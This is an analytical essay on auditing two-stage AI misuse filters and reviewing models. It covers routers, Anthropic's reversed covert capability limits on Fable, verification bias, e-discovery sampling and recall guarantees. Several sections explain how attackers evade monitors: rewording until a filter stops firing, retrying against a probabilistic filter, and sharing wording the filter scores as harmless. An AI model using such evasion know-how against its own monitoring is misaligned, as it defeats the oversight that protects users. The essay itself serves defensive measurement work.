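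The numbers are invented, and Turley's statement did not include the share of messages the router moves or the share of sensitive messages it misses. Still, the formula shows that OpenAI can limit the damage from misses by improving the usual model. Anthropic has less room to do this because its filter is meant to keep certain requests from reaching the strong model. Safety training can make Fable more likely to refuse, but an attacker who gets past both the filter and the training reaches the most capable model.

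Users also behave differently with the two systems. Someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to keep rewording a request until Fable's filter misses it. A person in distress usually isn't trying to get past ChatGPT's router, although a user attached to a particular model might learn to avoid subjects that trigger a switch. Tests on ordinary messages are therefore more informative about the router than about the filter.

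A router also needs a reliable way to learn which choices were right. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a general router that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model, and learns partly from users' preferences and how often they switch models. These signals are reasonable for coding questions, but someone in distress may prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that is good for them. If the safety router learned from the same signals, it might send too few messages to the careful model.

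### Passing warning signs between conversations

Some warning signs become clear only across several conversations. A question about medicine doses may look ordinary unless the same person talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a model trained for safety reasoning that writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

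The main model knows about earlier conversations only through the summaries, but even an incomplete summary gives it more information than it would have without one. OpenAI tested the changes on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, using difficult cases that ran across several conversations. Safe responses increased by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

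The size of the benefit is uncertain because OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. A 39% increase could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%, which would leave very different numbers of unsafe responses. OpenAI also trained the main model to use earlier context more carefully, so the summaries may not account for the whole increase.

OpenAI graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A summary could apparently score well on both measures and still omit an important warning sign, as long as everything it included was relevant and true. To measure omissions, a grader would have to read the original conversations and list the warning signs that the summary should have contained.

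OpenAI's May account covers summaries and training but doesn't mention the router, so it is unclear whether the router still works as it did in 2025.

### When users can't see the filter

Anthropic also included safeguards in the first release of Fable 5 that it intended to keep hidden from users. They applied to people using Fable to develop frontier language models, for example by building training software. The company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

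According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Fable less effective in these cases without telling the user, instead of falling back to another model. The methods included changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's internal states to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, and making small adjustments to its weights.

AI researchers and developers immediately accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", in statements collected by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. The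 company had believed that a hidden safeguard could be ready sooner and could be narrower, with very few false alarms.

Flagged requests of this kind now fall back to an Opus model, and the user gets a notice. Developers using Fable through Anthropic's API receive a reason for the refusal. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi considered the original policy a serious mistake and noted that Anthropic reversed it within 48 hours.

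Anthropic is right that visible notices make a filter easier to probe. If a notice appears whenever the filter acts, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears. With a hidden filter, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answers whether the filter has acted, which is slower and less certain.

But hiding the filter also takes that information away from everyone else. Suppose a university researcher asks Fable to speed up a training program, and the classifier wrongly flags the request. With a visible fallback, the researcher knows that a weaker model answered and can try another tool. If the filter is hidden, the researcher gets poor code from what appears to be the best model available and may conclude that the idea doesn't work. Nobody outside the company could count these false alarms, and the company would receive few complaints about them. In the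 Terminal-Bench tests, the fallback was visible, so the testers could report that a fifth of the attempts had fallen back and then compare the scores.

Hidden changes are also a more direct problem for alignment claims than ordinary filters. A retriever or router leaves the strong model as the developer tested it, but steering vectors and adjusted weights change the model itself while it is running, so tests of the original don't necessarily apply. According to Anthropic's revised system card, early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Because of those failures, the company tracked signs of apparent distress and found that the launched version did not increase them. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the original safeguards because it was no longer relevant.

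Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the episode exposed a gap in companies' promises about their models. A company can publish a specification of how a model should behave and train the model to follow it, but still change its behaviour once it is in use. Forethought wants companies to take guarantees about the running system as seriously as the specification. The argument also applies to visible filters, but less strongly, because users can tell when a different model has answered.

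Willison welcomed the change that made the safeguard visible but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

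## How to measure and limit what the filter drops

Doctors rarely give everyone the definitive test for a disease. Screening for prostate cancer often starts with a blood test for a protein called PSA, and doctors recommend a biopsy only to men with a high result. Researchers then learn how many men with high PSA have cancer but little about the others. If they calculate the blood test's recall from the biopsied men alone, the figure is too high, because most of the cancers that the test missed aren't in the data. This error is called verification bias, and it is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

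A monitoring log has the same problem in an extreme form. In the example of 1,000,000 conversations, the filter passed every harmful conversation in the log, so the filter's recall, estimated from the log alone, would be 100% instead of 80%. TikTok's test videos all came from its filter's output, so they also exclude whatever the filter dropped.

### Correcting for people who never had the second test

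If some people with a negative first result also get the definitive test, statisticians can estimate how many cases the first test missed. The standard method is the Begg-Greenes correction. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, using a hypothetical programme that screens 500 patients by imaging.

| Imaging result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
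|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, imaging detected 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. The correction scales each group up to its full size:

corrected recall = estimated cases with an abnormal result ÷ estimated cases in both groups

This gives 67 out of 117, or 57%. The naive figure was so high because three-quarters of the patients with abnormal images had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal images.

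The correction assumes that, among patients with the same imaging result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to have the disease as those who didn't. If doctors had picked the 40 patients because of their symptoms, disease would probably be more common among them than among the other 360, and the correction would overestimate the number of missed cases. A company that examined only the dropped conversations that users had complained about would make the same mistake. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* that the method fails when nobody with a negative result gets the definitive test. They recommend giving the test to a random share of people with negative results.

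Even with a random share, the estimate can depend on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one case it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study that reported a corrected recall of 100% for a cervical cancer test. The researchers had found no missed cases, and finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%. This problem is worst for good screening tests, because they miss few cases.

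### How lawyers check discarded documents

In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents that the other side has a right to see. A large company may have millions to search, so its lawyers use keywords or a trained classifier to discard most of them. Lawyers call the discarded documents the null set, and they call the share of those documents that is relevant elusion.

In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered whether a drug company should check the documents that its keyword search had discarded. The company offered to discuss more keywords if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that something was missing, but they would have had to guess at documents they had never seen. The plaintiffs wanted the company to read a random sample of the discarded documents and hand over any relevant ones. The judge sided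 with the plaintiffs and noted that the company had given no evidence that sampling would be unduly expensive.

Low elusion doesn't mean high recall. In the example, only 200 of the 900,000 dropped conversations are harmful, an elusion of about 0.02%, but the filter has missed a fifth of all the harmful conversations. An auditor has to convert elusion into a number of missed items and compare that with the number found.

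A sample of the discards also doesn't measure mistakes at the second stage. The same court's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) therefore required samples from three groups when a classifier had discarded documents: 500 that the reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had read and rejected, and 2,000 that the classifier had discarded. An expert reads all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Each sample gives an estimate of the number of relevant documents in its group, and recall is the estimate for the first group divided by the sum of all three.

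The million conversations fall into the same three groups.

| Group | Conversations | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the reviewing model | 1,752 | 760 |
| Read and cleared by the reviewing model | 98,248 | 40 |
| Dropped by the filter | 900,000 | 200 |

Suppose an auditor sampled only the dropped conversations, estimated the 200 misses correctly, and assumed that the reviewing model was always right. Recall would appear to be 1,752 out of 1,952, or 90%, when it is really 76%. The auditor would be counting false alarms as catches and leaving out the 40 harmful conversations that the reviewing model cleared. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by the e-discovery association ACEDS, gives a legal example in which the same shortcut makes a recall of 37% look like 76%.

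Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a test in which the law firm Redgrave had 24 people review 45,004 documents with the help of a classifier. A sample of the classifier's discards contained nothing relevant, so the standard check put recall at 100%. An expert's blind reading of a sample from the whole collection put it at 64%, because the reviewers had wrongly rejected many relevant documents that the classifier had passed to them. After seeing an AI tool's reasoning, the expert changed ten of his own "not relevant" decisions. Unless that reasoning misled him, he had originally missed about 12% of the documents he came to consider relevant.

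Even the three-group sample covers only documents that passed any earlier keyword search. The *Broiler Chicken* order assumes this search was adequate. If the keywords keep 50% of the relevant documents and the later review finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%, but an audit that starts after the keyword search would report 70%.

Courts don't always require a company to disclose what it has measured. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a June 2026 decision in which the judge let LinkedIn narrow its documents with 25 search terms before a generative AI tool read them. Feeding the tool several terabytes would have been a substantial burden, and the plaintiffs hadn't argued that the terms were too narrow. The judge also refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for the AI's decisions, because the plaintiffs hadn't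 identified a specific deficiency. But elusion estimates are among the best evidence of a deficiency, so outsiders who must identify a deficiency first may never get the estimates.

### Sampling the 900,000

The samples typically used in legal document review are too small to detect rare harms. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's odd fixation on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Two percent of 900,000 discarded conversations is 18,000, but the auditor is looking for only 200. A random sample of 2,399 has a 59% chance of containing none of those 200.

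A random sample of 10,000 is one-ninetieth of the dropped conversations, so it would contain about two harmful ones on average. The chance that it contains none is:

(1 − 1/90)²⁰⁰ ≈ 11%

An auditor who finds none can't conclude that the filter missed nothing. If the filter had missed 270, a sample of this size would still come up empty about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the auditor can rule out only totals above about 270. With 800 harmful conversations passed, the filter's recall could be as low as 75%. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the sample size and multiply by the number of dropped items.)

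Finding two harmful conversations, the most likely result, is hardly more informative. The best estimate is then 180 misses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to 650, which puts the filter's recall between 55% and 97%. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, the auditor would need to sample roughly 290,000 conversations, nearly three times as many as the filter normally sends to the reviewing model.

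Someone also has to decide which sampled conversations are harmful. If the reviewing model does this with a false positive rate of 1%, it will flag about 100 harmless conversations along with the one or two harmful ones. Multiplying all those flags by 90 would give an estimate of over 9,000 misses, so people have to check the flags. They also have to check some of the conversations the model clears, or the audit will leave out harm that neither stage detects.

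Repeating an audit until it passes makes the result unreliable, because each new sample is another chance to pass by luck. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice in which reviewers sample the discards, continue the review if the sample contains anything relevant, and then sample again. If a developer made five adjustments that didn't improve the filter and drew a fresh sample of 10,000 after each, the chance of at least one clean sample would be 43%, even though the filter still missed 200 harmful conversations.

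### Sampling near the threshold

An auditor can find more of the harmful conversations that a filter missed by sampling heavily from those that scored just below its threshold. Suppose the filter dropped 900,000 conversations, 200 of them harmful. The 90,000 with the highest scores include 180 of the harmful ones, and the other 810,000 include 20. The auditor samples 5,000 from each group.

| | Dropped conversations | Harmful | Sampled | Expected harmful in sample | Misses each one represents |
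|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 90,000 | 180 | 5,000 | 10 | 18 |
| Far below the threshold | 810,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 162 |

The sample now contains about ten harmful conversations instead of two, and the standard error of the estimated total falls from 133 to 79. The auditor has to weight the groups separately, because treating the ten as if they came from a simple random sample would give an estimate of about 900 misses.

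But this design makes it harder to rule out a large number of confident mistakes. The sample from the lower group will contain nothing harmful 88% of the time, and the auditor could then conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the group contains at most about 485 misses. The simple random sample had a limit of 270 for all the dropped conversations. If attackers have found wording that the filter scores as completely harmless, their messages will be in the lower group, which the auditor now samples less heavily.

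Auditors who suspect a particular blind spot can sample it separately. Long prompts would have been a good group to sample for the Gemini probe that averaged its score over every token. A blind spot that nobody suspects gets no separate sample and remains part of the 810,000.

### Choosing a threshold to meet a promise

An audit measures the recall of a filter that is already running. A developer can also start with a promised recall and choose the threshold to meet it. The simplest method is to collect a random sample of harmful items, run the filter on them, and calculate the lowest true recall that is still reasonably consistent with the result. If the filter passes every one of n items, the limit at 95% confidence is:

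lowest plausible recall = 0.05^(1/n)

To promise that a filter catches at least 98% of harmful items, you need to test it on 149 harmful items with no misses, and promising 99% takes 299 (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Doomed from the Start*). Even a perfect filter needs this many examples.

Finding enough examples of a rare harm takes a lot of review. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, someone has to go through about 149,000 random conversations to find 149 harmful ones. Using a company's file of past attacks instead reintroduces verification bias if an earlier filter found those attacks, because the new filter may do well on them by detecting the same things as the old one.

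Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, developed guarantees for a first stage that passes on a fixed number of top-scoring items. They wanted the candidate set to contain enough relevant items from each of several groups, such as small and large businesses, even if the first stage scored one group badly. For each group and each possible number of candidates, they calculate a cautious lower estimate of how many relevant items would get through on average. Picking the smallest number whose estimate meets the target favours estimates that are too high by luck, and with 50 numbers to choose from, at least one may be.

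Wang and Joachims offer two solutions. Suppose the developer accepts a 10% chance of failure and considers up to 50 candidates per group. The developer doesn't need to test the largest size, 50, because the method assumes that many candidates are enough.

- The union rule divides the 10% among the other 49 sizes, so each estimate has only about a 0.2% chance of being too high. There is then at least a 90% chance that all 49 are valid, and whichever size the developer picks is safe.
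- The monotone rule lets each estimate have the full 10% chance of being too high, but a size qualifies only if every larger size also meets the target. Suppose 20 candidates are truly needed. To choose fewer, the developer would need a passing estimate for 19, which is really too few, and that happens at most 10% of the time.

The monotone rule works because adding candidates can't reduce the number of relevant items, so only the estimate just below the true requirement can cause a failure. In simulations based on 30,000 search queries, only the monotone rule and the union rule consistently passed on enough relevant items from both groups, and the monotone rule chose smaller candidate sets. A method that made no allowance for uncertainty in its estimate failed more often for the group with less reliable data.

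A worse first stage doesn't break the guarantee, but it makes the candidate set larger. The second stage then has more to process, which gives the developer a financial reason to improve the first stage. The guarantee applies to the average over many requests, so an individual user may still get no relevant candidates from a group.

The estimates can come from ordinary clicks, even though users click only on what they see. If a user had a one-in-twenty chance of seeing an item, a click on it counts as twenty. This works only if every item under consideration had some chance of being seen. In medicine, Day and colleagues' advice to test some people with negative results meets the same requirement. A monitor can meet it by sending a random sample of dropped conversations to the reviewing model.

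### Guarantees for cascades

Ruan and colleagues applied a promised recall to a sequence of filters. Their system checks an AI agent after each of its first six steps and stops it if an activation probe predicts failure. Recall here is the share of would-be successful attempts that the system allows to finish.

Recall has to be guaranteed for the checks as a group, because together they can drop more successful attempts than any one does alone. If two checks each let through 98% of the successful attempts, the pair lets through 98% when they stop the same attempts and 96% when they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried 46,656 combinations of settings on a validation set, kept those whose overall recall beat the target by at least two percentage points, and chose the one that saved the most computing.

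They tested four recall targets with three models in two environments. In all 24 configurations, mean recall was within 0.024 of the target. With a target of 90%, the best configuration saved 60% of the tokens that the agent would otherwise have generated. The method controls recall well in practice but doesn't guarantee it, because some means fell slightly below the target and individual runs varied more. For a formal guarantee, the developer has to freeze the chosen settings and test them once on new data. If the test fails, the system stops no attempts. A misuse monitor built this way would have to send everything to the strong model until its developer had enough examples.

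Successful attempts were common in most of these experiments, whereas a misuse monitor looks for something rare. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how a guarantee can fail to cover rare items. Its system decides whether documents meet a condition described in words. A small model reads extracts first, then the whole document if it is unsure, and GPT-5.5 decides the remaining cases. The system guarantees that, with 95% probability, its answers agree with GPT-5.5's on at least 90% of all documents, but it doesn't guarantee any level of recall.

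In one test, the system had to identify the few customer-service dialogues that ended in a cancellation. It was right 90.7% of the time, but its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" groups, was only 0.594. Together, these figures imply an F1 score of roughly 0.24 for the cancellations. For rare harms, the guarantee has the same weakness as the overall error limit in agreement-based cascading, which a filter could meet by dropping every conversation.

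The reported results also raise doubts about the weaker guarantee. In the cancellation test, agreement with GPT-5.5 fell below 90% in 6 of 20 runs, when a 95% guarantee should allow about one. He and colleagues acknowledge that their violation counts conflict with those in an earlier version and still need checking against the run logs. The problem could therefore be in the records or software rather than the proof.

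### Adding up the error budgets

A developer who wants one guarantee covering both a filter and a reviewing model has to divide two limits between them: the share of harmful items that may be missed, and the chance that a test result is misleadingly good.

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the system's recall is at least 90%. The developer could require each stage to miss at most 5% of the harmful items it receives, and allow each test a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Both tests are then right with at least 95% probability, in which case the system's recall is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%. If the reviewing model's 5% limit instead came from a random sample of all harmful items, the two stages together would miss at most 5% + 5% = 10%. This limit holds however much the stages' mistakes overlap, because the sum counts any items they both miss twice.

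Testing each stage separately requires 72 harmful items per stage with no misses, while testing the whole system from end to end requires only 29 with no misses. The separate tests can share some items, because those that pass the filter can be reused for the second stage. A system with a true recall of 95% would catch all 29 items in the end-to-end test only 23% of the time, so a developer who wants a good chance of passing needs a larger test that allows a few misses.

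Testing the filter and the reviewing model separately is more useful when one of them changes. If the developer replaces the reviewing model, the filter's guarantee still holds and only the new model needs testing. Replacing the filter changes which items reach the reviewing model, so both need new tests.

He and colleagues divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among different settings of the same system, using up to 32 first-stage thresholds. For each of these, they test second-stage thresholds from strictest to most lenient and stop at the first failure. Because they stop there, they don't have to divide each share again among the second-stage thresholds, much as the monotone rule avoids dividing its allowed chance of error among 49 sizes.

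The budget also has to cover repeated use. A developer who recalibrates every week with a 5% chance of error should expect two or three bad weeks a year. To promise 95% recall in all 52 weeks, the developer would have to limit the chance of error to about 0.1% each week. That raises the number of harmful examples needed each week from 59 to 136, again with no misses.

### When future traffic is different

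All of these guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the data used to set the threshold, and the calculations behind them do not detect when this assumption fails. Ruan and colleagues say the probe and its thresholds need new labelled data when conditions change, and He and colleagues require a fresh sample for every new collection or period.

Suppose a filter passes 950 of 1,000 harmful conversations, meeting its 95% recall target. A new kind of attack then adds 500 harmful conversations, and the filter passes only 100 of them. Recall falls to 1,050 out of 1,500, or 70%, even though the filter and its threshold haven't changed. A fresh random sample of dropped conversations would eventually reveal the decline, but at these rates even a sample of 10,000 would contain only about five harmful ones.

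Attackers make this worse because they choose what to send after the developer has set the threshold. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter with 95% recall, an attacker who tried twenty times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could then reuse and share the wording that worked, and the filter's recall on those messages would be close to zero. Recalibrating on known attacks helps to catch them, but no sample of past traffic can guarantee recall against someone who is looking for gaps in the filter.

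### Random pass-through or a lower threshold

A developer who can run another 10,000 reviews could use them on a random sample of dropped conversations or on those that scored just below the threshold. Either choice adds 10% to the reviewing model's work.

As before, we assume that 180 of the 200 missed conversations are among the 90,000 nearest the threshold, and that the reviewing model would recognise 60% of them.

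| Use of 10,000 extra reviews | Harmful conversations received | Caught | Reviews per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pass-through | 2.2 | 1.3 | about 7,500 |
| Lower threshold | 20 | 12 | about 830 |

The lower threshold catches nine times as many harmful conversations as random pass-through, and probably more if harm becomes more common towards the threshold. Random pass-through is an inefficient way to catch harm, but it measures what the filter still misses, which a lower threshold can't do. If the newly escalated conversations contain little harm, the developer can conclude that lower-scoring ones contain even less only if the filter ranks conversations well, which is in doubt.

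If the million conversations are one day's traffic, passing a random 1,000 of the dropped conversations to the reviewing model each day adds 1% to its work and gives a sample of 30,000 in a month. If none of those conversations is harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the filter misses no more than about 90 harmful conversations a day on average. The developer can use the other 9,000 daily reviews to lower the filter's threshold.

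Random selection is also the one part of the system that attackers can't influence, because rewording a message can lower its score but not its chance of being drawn. If attackers sent the same successful message 100 times in a day, a random sample of 10,000 dropped conversations would have a 67% chance of including at least one copy, and a sample of 1,000 would have about an 11% chance, but someone would still have to recognise the message as an attack.
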